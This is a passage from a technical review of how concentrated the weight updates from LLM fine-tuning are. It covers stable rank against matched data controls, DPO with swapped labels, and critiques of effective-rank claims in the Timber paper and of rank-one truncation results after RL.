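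| Qwen3-0.6B, instruct | 12.7% | 0.124 | 0.342 | 2.8 | 72 |
| Qwen3-8B, instruct | 8.4% | 0.082 | 0.373 | 4.5 | 243 |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT | 9.8% | 0.080 | 0.336 | 4.2 | 137 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.4% | 0.012 | 0.336 | 27 | 114 |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL | 0.3% | 0.013 | 0.336 | 26 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 0.194 | 0.434 | 2.2 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 0.191 | 0.432 | 2.3 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 0.200 | 0.432 | 2.2 | 61 |

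The full range is 1.6 to 27 times below noise. The two highest figures come from the OLMo updates that are mostly below the rounding floor. Without them, the range is 1.6 to about 9 times.

The last column gives the average number of directions per matrix that are stronger than any in a noise matrix with the same total energy. These averages range from 22 to 243, and Abro and Tahir's 30 falls within that range. "A few strong directions" therefore means a small minority of a matrix's directions. In Qwen3-8B, for example, a typical matrix has more than 200 strong directions.

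Updates from instruction tuning are not consistently more or less concentrated than those of specialist models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the code specialist's update is more concentrated than the instruct model's, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B, both specialists' updates are much less concentrated than the instruct model's. The specialists had far more training as well as different data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of either. Even two instruction-tuned versions of the same base can differ widely. The official Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct update has a stable rank of 0.280, almost three times the 0.097 of Altaf's own SFT run, and Altaf could not explain the difference.

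### Why being far below noise proves little

Pretrained weights are also far from random. Stable rank averages 0.178 across Qwen2.5-0.5B's weight matrices and 0.140 across SmolLM2-360M's, both less than half the noise value. The difference between the two unrelated OLMo checkpoints was 4.4 times below noise, almost as far as Altaf's SFT update on Qwen (4.5 times).

A random matrix with independent entries is the least structured comparison, and almost any weight change produced by training will be more concentrated. One likely reason is that gradients are concentrated, so the sum of thousands of training steps keeps a few dominant directions regardless of the data. Altaf cites earlier work to support this explanation but did not test it.

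Comparing an update with the pretrained weights is more demanding. The stable rank of Altaf's SFT, Wikipedia and code updates was 46–48% lower than that of the weights on Qwen and 75–86% lower on SmolLM2. But in Qwen's down projection, one of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer, the SFT update had a slightly higher stable rank than the weights (0.139 compared with 0.135). The threshold count can't show the difference, since it gives 97% for the SFT update and 98% for the weights.

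Even this comparison shows only that the weight changes from fine-tuning are more concentrated than the weights pretraining produced. Attributing that concentration to alignment requires a matched control, which is a fine-tune run the same way on data with no alignment content.

### Instructions, encyclopedia articles, code and scrambled text

Altaf trained each model on three such controls. The first was Wikipedia articles and the second was Python code. The third was the same Wikipedia articles with the words of each document in random order, which keeps the vocabulary but leaves little to learn beyond how often each word occurs. The optimiser settings and the number of training tokens were the same as for SFT. The average stable ranks were:

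| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (SFT) | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code, same tokens as SFT | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Python code, same steps as SFT | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Wikipedia with shuffled words | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

On Qwen, instruction tuning (SFT) produces updates with about the same stable rank as training on Wikipedia or code for the same number of tokens. The differences are below 0.005, and their 95% intervals include zero. On SmolLM2, stable rank does depend on the data, but SFT falls between Wikipedia and code, so its stable rank doesn't distinguish it from training on ordinary text.

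The intervals cover variation between layers within a run, but not between runs. To estimate the variation between runs, Altaf repeated the SFT, Wikipedia and code runs once each with a new random seed and a new data sample. Stable rank changed by at most 0.0014 on Qwen and 0.0003 on SmolLM2. Two runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the differences between datasets on SmolLM2 are at least 15 times larger than these changes.

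Although the runs were matched on tokens, the code runs needed only about 700 optimiser steps, compared with about 1,850 for SFT, because Python files are long and fill each training sequence. Altaf therefore trained two more code models for as many steps as SFT, which took 2.5 to 2.7 times as many tokens of code. The extra training made the code updates less concentrated, which moved them further from SFT on both models. This agrees with Biderman and colleagues, who saw energy ranks rise over a much longer run on code. Two updates are therefore hard to compare unless they come from similar amounts of training.

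The SFT and control runs also processed equal amounts of text, but the SFT runs learned only from the answers, while the control runs learned from every token. A control with the same question-and-answer format but meaningless or irrelevant answers would be a closer match. Both models are below one billion parameters and were trained on only a few million tokens, so the comparison doesn't cover larger models or longer training. The released models can't fill this gap because their developers did not train matching controls.

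The shuffled words gave the most concentrated update on both models, with a single direction holding 9% of the energy on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. This held in every type of matrix and every quarter of the network. On Qwen, the update's norm was about the same as that of the Wikipedia update, so the concentration wasn't the result of a small update. Altaf did not repeat these runs with a second seed, but the difference is far larger than any seed effect in the other runs.

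Altaf tested one explanation for the concentrated update from scrambled text, that training on it mostly pushes the model towards frequent words. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the strongest direction of the update had an average correlation of 0.33 with word frequency. But the correlation was also 0.25 for SFT and 0.19 for code, whose updates are much less concentrated. The cause is still unknown. The lowest stable rank came from the data with the least to learn from, which is evidence against treating low rank as a sign that the model learned something small and well targeted.

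### Real and scrambled preferences

Altaf had a closer control for preference training. One run applied DPO to the Qwen SFT model, using 10,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A second run used the same pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of them. The text and the amount of training were identical, but the labels no longer favoured one kind of answer overall.

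On about 190 pairs held back from training, the first model preferred the chosen answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is chance. Yet the two updates had the same norm and almost the same spectrum:

| Measure | DPO | DPO with half the labels swapped | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count at 1% | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.996 |
| Entropy effective rank | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.928 |
| Energy rank at 90% | 0.536 | 0.537 | 0.716 |
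| Participation ratio | 0.295 | 0.304 | 0.754 |
| Stable rank | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.436 |

The 0.002 difference in stable rank is about twice the difference between two seeds of the real DPO run, so it may not be due to chance. But it is only about 0.5% of the difference between the DPO update and random noise. Nearly all of the concentration in this DPO update must therefore come from something other than learning which answers people prefer.

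But the DPO model had not learned very much. Its average loss over the real run was 0.69, close to the ln 2 (0.693) of a model that has learned nothing. A second seed reached 74% on the held-out pairs, so the strength of learning varied considerably between runs. With stronger or longer preference training, the learned part might be large enough to change the update's shape. Altaf ran this experiment on one model, with a single control run, and did no RL training. The OLMo RL update can't replace the missing RL run because so much of it could be rounding.

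Paul (2026), whom Altaf cites, uses stable rank together with other features of LoRA updates to tell training objectives apart. The two results are compatible because a classifier can use small differences between layers that don't show up in an average over all the matrices.

### The same shape in different directions

None of the rank measures depends on an update's directions. To see whether the data affects them, Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix's update in two runs, A and B, and calculated the subspace overlap:

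$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\|U_A^{\mathsf T}U_B\|_F^2}{16}$$

The columns of U_A and U_B are the 16 directions. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space. For two random sets it is 16 divided by the number of rows in the matrix, or 0.018 for 896 rows and 0.125 for 128. The average over all of Qwen's matrices is about 0.04.

A second measure is the signed cosine, which treats each update as one long list of numbers, as in the test of parentage. For random updates of 896 by 896 it is typically within about 0.001 of zero. The results were:

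| Pair of runs | Overlap, Qwen | Cosine, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Cosine, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.189 | 0.51 | 0.420 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.49 | 0.329 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.083 | 0.34 | 0.337 |
| SFT and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| SFT and code | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| Wikipedia and shuffled words | 0.21 | 0.068 | 0.18 | 0.100 |

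The cosine clearly separates the datasets. It is at least 0.08 for two runs on the same kind of data and below 0.01 for SFT paired with either control. On Qwen, stable rank couldn't separate these runs. The data therefore affects an update's direction much more than its shape.

SFT and Wikipedia updates on Qwen overlap about five times as much as random ones, even though their cosine is almost zero. This is possible because the overlap depends only on output directions, not on their signs. For example, two rank-one updates u v₁ᵀ and u v₂ᵀ with perpendicular input directions v₁ and v₂ write to the same output direction u, so their output overlap is complete but their cosine is 0. An update and its negative also overlap completely, but their cosine is −1. Altaf concludes that the overlap between unrelated runs reflects directions that fine-tuning uses in general. A researcher who found the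 same overlap between two alignment runs could easily mistake it for a shared "alignment subspace".

The signed cosine also distinguishes real preferences from scrambled ones. The real DPO run overlapped with its second seed by 0.28 and with the swapped control by 0.27, but its cosine was 0.084 with the second seed and 0.040 with the control. The cosine between the second seed and the control was 0.001.

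The cosine of 0.084 between the two real runs may reflect shared training data rather than what the model learned about preferences, because the runs had 16% of their training pairs in common. If every pair contributed an independent vector of the same length to the update, that overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.16. Between the second seed and the control, half of the shared pairs have reversed labels, so their contributions would cancel and leave a cosine near zero, as observed. Shared data may not explain every cosine of this size, though, since the two Wikipedia runs on Qwen had a cosine of 0.080 with only 1% of their data in common. Two DPO runs on completely separate pairs would show whether the similarity depends on shared data.

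Evidence from other groups about the direction of updates is mixed. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which SFT updates for different tasks had cosines with large absolute values, while RL updates were nearly perpendicular. Altaf's cosines between updates from SFT data and updates from the other data were close to zero. The results may differ because Altaf's datasets differ in format as well as subject, whereas two SFT tasks usually share a question-and-answer layout.

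*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) studied 29 training steps in released models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, including SFT, DPO and several kinds of RL. It expressed each update in terms of the pretrained matrix's singular directions and found no clear geometric difference between SFT and RL. This agrees with Altaf's finding that the type of training has little effect on an update's shape, and extends it to larger models and to RL. But all 29 steps are post-training, so the study has no equivalent of the Wikipedia or shuffled-word runs.

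They also compared each SFT update with the update from the next stage, using the part of each that connects pretrained input directions to new output directions. The cosines were all small, so the researchers compared them with cosines between random matrices of the same shapes. Six of the twelve pairs had cosines significantly below zero, which means the later stage undid a little of what SFT had done. Three were slightly above zero, and three were indistinguishable from chance.

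When SFT and RL started separately from the same base model, their updates were much more alike. Qi and colleagues describe the two updates in one pair of 14-billion-parameter models as nearly identical in direction and size, and they suggest that data and computing power matter more than the choice of algorithm. However, the starting model for that pair needs to be checked first. They list it as Qwen3-14B, which had already been through post-training, although for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models they subtract the base version. If both 14B models were actually trained from the base version, both calculated updates would include the same large difference between the base version and Qwen3-14B, and they would look nearly identical whatever the SFT and RL runs had done.

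## When the rank of the whole weight matrix does not change

A rank measure can also describe the whole weight matrix W instead of the update. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the effective rank of W before and after post-training, the fine-tuning stages that turn a base model into an assistant. It hardly changed, and they took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. But a random update of the same size also leaves the effective rank almost unchanged, even when the update ruins the model.

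### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human raters judged its answers at least as good as those of the April 2023 version of GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases.

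Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and aligned models token by token. They had an aligned model write an answer, then gave the base model the text before each token and checked how highly it ranked that token. The aligned model's token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time, and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However" and "cannot". This is good evidence that the two models share most of their knowledge, but it may understate what alignment does. The base model was always given the aligned model's earlier words, and a few changed words at the start, such as an apology, can turn the rest of an answer into a refusal.

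In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used objectively scored tests instead of human preferences. Performance in mathematics, coding and other tasks improved as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

This dispute arises partly because "knowledge" and "superficial" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both words with a quantity they can estimate, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, training data or an adapter. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, the base models they studied scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes,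 raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A smaller base model, Olmo 3 7B, needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score, whereas after post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little. Post-training had included GSM8K training data, which may partly explain this difference. The lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs could exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not say how short a program must be to count as superficial, because they see no principled cutoff.

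None of this work predicts a particular rank. The GSM8K training set used in the experiments takes up about 30 million bits, and the smallest model has 3 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning on that data would probably produce an almost full-rank update, even though anyone with the data and the training code could reproduce it.

### The evidence from effective rank

Wu and colleagues compared seven base models (three from the Llama 3 series and four from Qwen3, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions. They used the entropy effective rank of σ and published values for a few layers. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank of the query matrix rose from 2,629 to 2,630, and that of the key matrix stayed at 848. The largest relative change in effective rank among the matrices they plotted was 0.26%, in a query matrix of Qwen3-8B.

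They inferred that post-training largely preserves the singular subspaces of the weights, and that the model therefore keeps what it learned in pretraining. The first conclusion doesn't follow, because the effective rank does not depend on the directions of the singular vectors.

This measure also varies little between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B come from different companies and were pretrained separately, yet their effective ranks average 85.1% and 86.1% of the maximum.

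### Why W can hide the update

In the seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Altaf measured, the updates are between 1% and 13% of the size of the original weights. For a 1024-by-1024 matrix W whose weights have a typical size of w, the root mean square of the singular values is 32w. A random update with 13% of W's norm has a largest singular value of about 8w, and by Weyl's inequality, no singular value of W can move by more than that. The large singular values usually shift far less, because a random update isn't aligned with W. The energies of the two matrices roughly add, so a 13% update raises the total by only 1.7%.

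In the earlier example of a planted direction, the 1000-by-1000 noise matrix can stand for W, and the direction of strength 200 for a rank-one update with 20% of W's norm. The update lowers the entropy effective rank from 805 to 800, or by 0.6%. A random full-rank update of the same size would leave it at about 805, because the sum of two independent noise matrices is another noise matrix. The effective rank of the updated matrix is therefore nearly the same whether the update has rank 1 or rank 1,000.

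Real weights are not pure noise, and their smallest singular values can change a lot relative to their size. Weyl's inequality therefore doesn't determine how much the effective rank of a real model's weights can change.

### A random update that ruins the model

To test this, Altaf first reproduced the original measurement on two of the same pairs. Post-training changed the effective rank of W by an average of 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06% in Qwen3-8B. Altaf then replaced the real update to each matrix with random numbers scaled to the same norm. Neither the real nor the random updates changed the effective rank by more than 0.5% in any of the seven pairs.

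To see what such updates do to a working model, Altaf added them to every attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen3-0.6B and ran all 1,319 GSM8K test problems:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base + random update, first draw | 4.1% | 0.50% |
| Base + random update, second draw | 4.8% | – |
| Base + real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
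| Instruct (base + real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Instruct + random update | 11.9% | – |

The random updates destroyed most of the model's ability to solve these problems, while the real update produced a working assistant. Some of the loss occurred because between 29% and 59% of the damaged base models' answers hit the length limit. But only 7–8% of the answers these models finished were right, compared with 63% for the intact base model.

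The update that keeps the real singular values but uses random directions has the same rank as the real update by every measure, so measuring the rank of ΔW instead of W would not have distinguished the harmful change from the useful one.

Tests on the running model also need careful interpretation. The random updates raised the base model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.1 to 33.1, but the real update raised it further, to 50.1, because an assistant no longer predicts plain web text well. The GSM8K scores in the table come from a plain-text prompt for the base model and a chat format for the instruct model. When Altaf added the real update to the base model and kept the plain-text prompt, accuracy was only 19.9%. Most of those answers reached the length limit, and 42% of the finished ones were right.

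In the seven pairs, the real updates changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random ones. Post-training therefore changes W differently from random updates, but this doesn't show whether it adds knowledge or only changes the format of answers. A comparison with a fine-tune of similar size that is known to teach new facts would be useful.

Altaf ran the damage test on only one model and one task, but a single destructive update that leaves the effective rank unchanged is enough to show that an unchanged effective rank doesn't imply a superficial change. The test isn't evidence that post-training is deep, either. Almost any update this small would leave the effective rank of W nearly unchanged, so measuring it can't show whether post-training is superficial or deep.

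### An edit based on the update's effective rank

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models, but measured it for ΔW. Post-trained models tend to beat their base models with one attempt at a problem but fall behind when both get many. Performance over many attempts is usually measured by pass@k, the share of problems with at least one right answer in k tries. Wu and colleagues attribute the reversal to a loss of variety in the answers, and their edit, Timber, moves the weights part of the way back towards the base model.

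Timber splits the update into its singular directions and keeps the strongest K at full strength, where K is the entropy effective rank of the update, rounded up. It multiplies the remaining singular values by a factor λ of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. A variant sets them to zero. The average score on five tests rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points in all seven models.

All seven models improved, which is unlikely to be pure chance, but the reported gains are probably too large. Wu and colleagues write that they chose λ for each model by its score on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems. For every model, the chosen λ also gave the highest average on the five reported tests, tied in one case. If λ is fixed at 0.2, the value they recommend, the mean gain over the seven models falls from 0.88 to 0.64 points. Each of the two largest gains also comes mostly from one test. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, accounts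 for about four fifths of the gain for Llama-3.1-8B, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, accounts for about the same share for Qwen3-0.6B.

Effective rank is an odd cutoff between strong and weak directions. In the running example, with one singular value of 20 and 999 of 1, the effective rank is 961, so Timber would keep 960 of the weak directions and shrink 39 others that are exactly as strong. For a square noise matrix, the same rule would keep about 80% of the directions and 99.4% of the energy. For real updates, it keeps 98.8% of the energy in Qwen3-8B and 98.9% in Qwen3-0.6B, so the edit changes only about the last 1%.

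Wu and colleagues compared this cutoff with eight fixed cutoffs on Qwen3-8B, each of which deleted all directions beyond a set rank or share of the energy. Timber had the best average over five tests, 74.84, while the others scored between 73.84 and 74.58. Its lead depends on GPQA-Diamond, because three of the fixed cutoffs had higher averages than Timber on the other four tests.

They also tried multiplying the whole update by a single factor, using Llama-3.2-1B. A factor of 0.95 raised the average score from 27.6 to 27.9, but lower factors reduced it, to 26.0 at 0.8. Timber reached 28.3. They concluded that uniform scaling is fragile, but the edits they compared differed greatly in size. A factor of 0.95 removes nearly 10% of the update's energy, about ten times as much as Timber can remove if the tail contains 1% of that energy.

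### Does the cutoff matter?

Altaf compared Timber on Qwen3-0.6B with two larger edits. One used stable rank as the cutoff, which left only 41% of the energy at full strength. The other scaled the whole update evenly until it had the same norm as after the stable-rank edit. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Edit | GSM8K, one attempt | GSM8K, eight attempts | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
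|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 62.3% | 85.1% | 25.9% |
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 0.0 (−0.8 to +0.8) | +0.2 (−1.4 to +1.8) | +0.9 (−2.1 to +4.0) |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | +0.7 (0.0 to +1.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to +2.3) | +0.4 (−2.5 to +3.5) |
| Timber, λ = 0.8 | – | – | +0.9 (−2.0 to +3.9) |
| Stable-rank cutoff | +0.6 (−0.5 to +1.7) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −4.6 (−9.3 to +0.2) |
| Whole update scaled | +3.4 (+2.4 to +4.5) | +2.7 (+1.1 to +4.2) | −3.1 (−7.1 to +0.9) |

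Altaf made the two larger edits stronger on GPQA-Diamond by multiplying the tail by 0.2 instead of 0.5. The matching factor for the whole update averaged 0.75 on GSM8K and would be about 0.66 on GPQA-Diamond.

In Altaf's test, Timber had no measurable effect on GSM8K. With λ = 0.2, the interval rules out a gain of more than about 0.8 points on a single attempt. Wu and colleagues found an average gain of only 0.3 points for this model at the same setting, which is consistent with Altaf's result because the test could not detect a gain that small.

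Scaling the whole update did better on GSM8K than either cutoff, although the scaled update was no smaller than the one the stable-rank edit produced. In this test, the gain seems to have come from shrinking the update, and using a rank measure to choose which directions to shrink did not help. The same approach did not improve accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, so a smaller update isn't better for every task.

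Wu and colleagues report their largest gain for this model on GPQA-Diamond, 5.1 points with λ = 0.8. Altaf's interval for that setting includes a gain of three points but not one of five. The 5.1-point figure comes from the same 198 questions and is about as uncertain, so the two results are closer than they look.

A more basic problem is that the unedited model performs at about chance level on this test. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the model scored 23.7% in Wu and colleagues' runs and 25.9% in Altaf's. This makes it hard to tell whether an edit improves reasoning. Pass@k is even harder to interpret. Scaling the whole update raised the share of questions with a right answer in four attempts from 46.6% to 54.0%, while single-answer accuracy fell. Four independent guesses would include a right answer 68% of the time, so the model may just have been answering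 more randomly.

Altaf's setup also differed from the original in its prompt, its method of extracting answers, and its limit on answer length, which was 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192. Doubling the limit did not reveal a gain (−0.3 points, interval −3.5 to +3.0). Altaf also ran the edited models in bf16, and rounding distorted Timber's small change by 16% of its size at λ = 0.2 and 25% at λ = 0.5.

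Altaf did not test Timber on larger models or in Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Wu and colleagues report gains there too, including a rise from 6.7% to as much as 13.3% on AIME'24 for Qwen3-0.6B. That test has only 30 problems, so the model solved at most two more. Their 6.7-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag is a better candidate for replication. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, though the edit might have changed how the model formats its answers rather than what it knows.

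## Keeping only the top directions and testing the model

Timber shrinks the weak directions of an update, and truncation deletes them. The experimenter splits each ΔW into its singular directions, keeps the k strongest, adds them to the base model and tests the result:

$$W_k = W_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Keeping none of the directions (k = 0) gives the base model, and keeping all of them gives the fine-tuned model. Testing the model as k increases shows how many directions a behaviour needs, which the singular values alone can't show. This number depends on the test, since one skill can need only a few of an update's directions while another needs many.

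In this work, "rank one" means one direction per matrix. Qwen3-8B has seven attention and feed-forward matrices in each of its 36 layers, so its rank-one version still has about 250 directions.

### One direction per matrix after RL

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the best-known truncation result in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They took reasoning models trained with various RL algorithms, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and kept only the strongest direction of each update. On average, these rank-one models reached 99.17% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. This is compatible with RL updates having nearly full exact rank, because exact rank also counts negligible directions.

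The result also held when Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by self-play on Kuhn poker, a very small card game. The trained model won 65% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and its rank-one version won 62%. Both scored 77% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems that the poker training did not include.

Cai and colleagues also describe the 99% as the share of the performance gain that one direction recovers, but they define it as the truncated model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's. If RL raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and a truncated model reaches 70%, that model has recovered half of the gain, but its relative accuracy is 87.5%. The two measures differ little when the ratio is close to 100%. In this example, a relative accuracy of 99.17% would mean 97% of the gain. The average can still hide shortfalls, because a few rank-one models did better than the fully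 trained ones and raised it.

### The surviving direction is amplified

Cai and colleagues don't add the top direction at its original strength. They first multiply it by a factor that gives it the norm of the whole update:

$$\alpha=\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\mathsf T}\|_F}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}}{\sigma_1}=\sqrt{\text{stable rank}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_1}}$$

In the running example, with one singular value of 20 and 999 of 1, the factor is √3.5, or 1.87, and the strength rises from 20 to 37.4. A direction that holds 4.2% of the energy, the average in Altaf's instruction-tuning update, would become about 4.9 times as strong.

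The paper calls the norm in this formula the "L2 norm", which for a matrix can mean either the spectral or the Frobenius norm. It must mean the Frobenius norm here, because the top direction has the same spectral norm as the whole update, and the factor would always be 1 if the spectral norm were used. The paper also reports that the unscaled top direction has 19.3% of the norm of an RL update, but this figure would be 100% with the spectral norm. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure and explicitly names the Frobenius norm.

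For RL, the top direction has 19.3% of the norm, or 3.7% of the energy, so rescaling it to the full norm multiplies it by about 5.2. When Cai and colleagues varied the strength, accuracy rose quickly, levelled off and peaked at about 0.7 of the full norm, which is still 3.6 times the direction's original strength. Ye and colleagues write that without rescaling, the direction would be too weak to have an effect.

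When an update is small, its effect on behaviour is roughly the sum of the effects that its directions would have separately. If making the top direction 5.2 times as strong reproduces the whole effect, that direction originally caused about 19% of it, or 28% if a factor of 3.6 is enough. That is a large contribution from 3.7% of the energy, but most of the effect would still have come from the other directions. This fits another experiment in the paper, which tested other single directions from the same updates. The strongest did best, but several others also improved reasoning substantially.

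One amplified direction per matrix is therefore enough to produce the trained model's level of reasoning, but the rest of the update may still have contributed.

### Why the same test fails after SFT

Cai and colleagues found no such recovery after SFT or distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers. They conclude that rank-one dominance is distinctive of RL, although in their appendix they report a weaker form in DPO and in online distillation, where the model trains on its own answers with a teacher's guidance. The table gives their results on MATH-500. The energy shares and amplification factors are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's average norm shares.

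| Training | Average norm of update | Energy in top direction | Amplification | Relative accuracy, one direction | Relative accuracy, 90% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, teacher's answers | 21.24 | 1.6% | 7.9 | 1.5% | 23.3% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 0.6% | 13.0 | 2.5% | 46.8% |
| Distillation, own answers | 1.46 | 1.1% | 9.6 | 56.4% | 89.3% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 1.3% | 8.8 | 62.3% | 93.3% |
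| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 3.7% | 5.2 | 100% | 100% |

The larger the update, the worse its rank-one version did. The top direction's share of the energy predicts the results less well than update size does. This share is slightly higher for distillation on a teacher's answers than for DPO, yet DPO did far better when only the top direction was kept.

Rescaling could explain this pattern. After rescaling, the SFT direction has a strength of about 10.75, while the RL direction has a strength of 0.01. For comparison, a 4096-by-4096 random matrix with weights of typical size 0.02 has a largest singular value of 2.56. Pretrained matrices have stronger top directions than that, but a single added direction of strength 10.75 could still overwhelm a layer.

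The accuracies suggest that amplifying the one remaining direction damaged the SFT model, beyond the effect of discarding the others. A relative accuracy of 2.5% means the rank-one SFT model solved at most 2.5% of the problems. The same base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, solved 62% after only the first 5% of an RL run, so it must have solved far more than 2.5% before any training. If the figures are ratios of accuracies, as Cai and colleagues define them, the truncated SFT update did much worse than no update at all. Truncating the SFT update without rescaling would be a fairer comparison with RL.

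Amplification can't explain the last column, because keeping 90% of the directions keeps nearly all the energy and the amplification factor is close to 1. The weakest tenth of the directions holds less than 0.1% of the energy in a square noise matrix and a few per cent in an oblong feed-forward matrix. It would be surprising if deleting so little halved an SFT model's accuracy. When Wu and colleagues deleted the tail of Qwen3-8B's post-training update, average scores stayed within about one point of Timber's. The SFT and distillation figures therefore need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

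In an appendix on "approximate low rank", Cai and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why RL updates are more concentrated. RL trains on the model's own answers, which keeps the model close to what it could already do. Clipping and similar constraints limit each change. The improvement may also depend on a small number of important tokens. Their runs can't separate the first two causes. SFT and ordinary distillation have neither, DPO has only the constraints, and online distillation and RL have both.

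They also write that the low-rank property is completely absent in SFT and distillation, which is too strong. The top direction of the SFT update holds 0.6% of the energy, which is also well above the roughly 0.1% for a 4096-by-4096 noise matrix. The RL update is itself not low-rank by energy, because its strongest 1% of directions hold only about 13%. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, likewise found that singular values fall off more steeply after RL than after SFT in the middle and late layers of models that process images, but they did not test truncated updates.

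If the norm of 0.01 is the average per matrix, a typical weight in a 4096-by-4096 matrix changes by about 0.0000024, far less than half a bf16 step for a weight of 0.02. Rounding would therefore remove most of such a small direction when it is added to a bf16 model. Running the truncated model in 32-bit precision avoids this.

### Truncation without amplification

In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) truncated SFT updates without rescaling them. They fine-tuned three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on classification tasks whose data contain misleading shortcuts. In CivilComments, for instance, comments that mention certain identity groups are often labelled toxic, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as toxic. They measured reliance on the shortcut as the accuracy gap between examples where it works and examples where it doesn't.

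In all 12 combinations of model and task, keeping between 5% and 20% of the directions lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points and narrowed the gap by 23% to 68%. SFT updates can therefore lose most of their directions with little effect on accuracy, at least when the model only has to choose a label. But 5% of the directions in an 896-wide matrix is still 45, so the truncated updates are far from rank one.

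Sun and Troitskii propose that the task is mostly in the strong directions and the shortcut in the weak ones. They compared the strongest k directions with the weakest k and with k chosen at random from the same update. The strongest did best, followed by the random ones and then the weakest. They interpret this as an effect of the directions' order rather than their energy, but the comparison doesn't separate the two, because a random tenth of the directions holds about a tenth of the energy on average, while the strongest tenth holds much more.

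Truncation also makes the update smaller, which moves the model back towards the base model, which never learned the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii give an example from a film-review task in which they added a marker to every negative review. Fine-tuning reduced Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on balanced test data to about 51%, and truncation brought it back to about 87%, the base model's level. They acknowledge that part of the improvement on the other tasks may also come from moving back towards the base model.

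Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, truncated the RL update of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model without amplifying what remained. They kept the top 80% of the directions, which held about 96% of the energy, and accuracy on the AIME24 competition problems fell from 50.8% to 44.2%. This seems to contradict Cai and colleagues, because if one direction is enough, removing the weakest fifth should do no harm.

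But the model answered each of the 30 problems four times, so its score fell from 61 correct answers out of 120 to 53. Chance could produce a difference that small. The result is a reason to test RL updates at their original strength on larger tests, but it is not yet evidence that the weakest directions matter.

### What happens to other abilities

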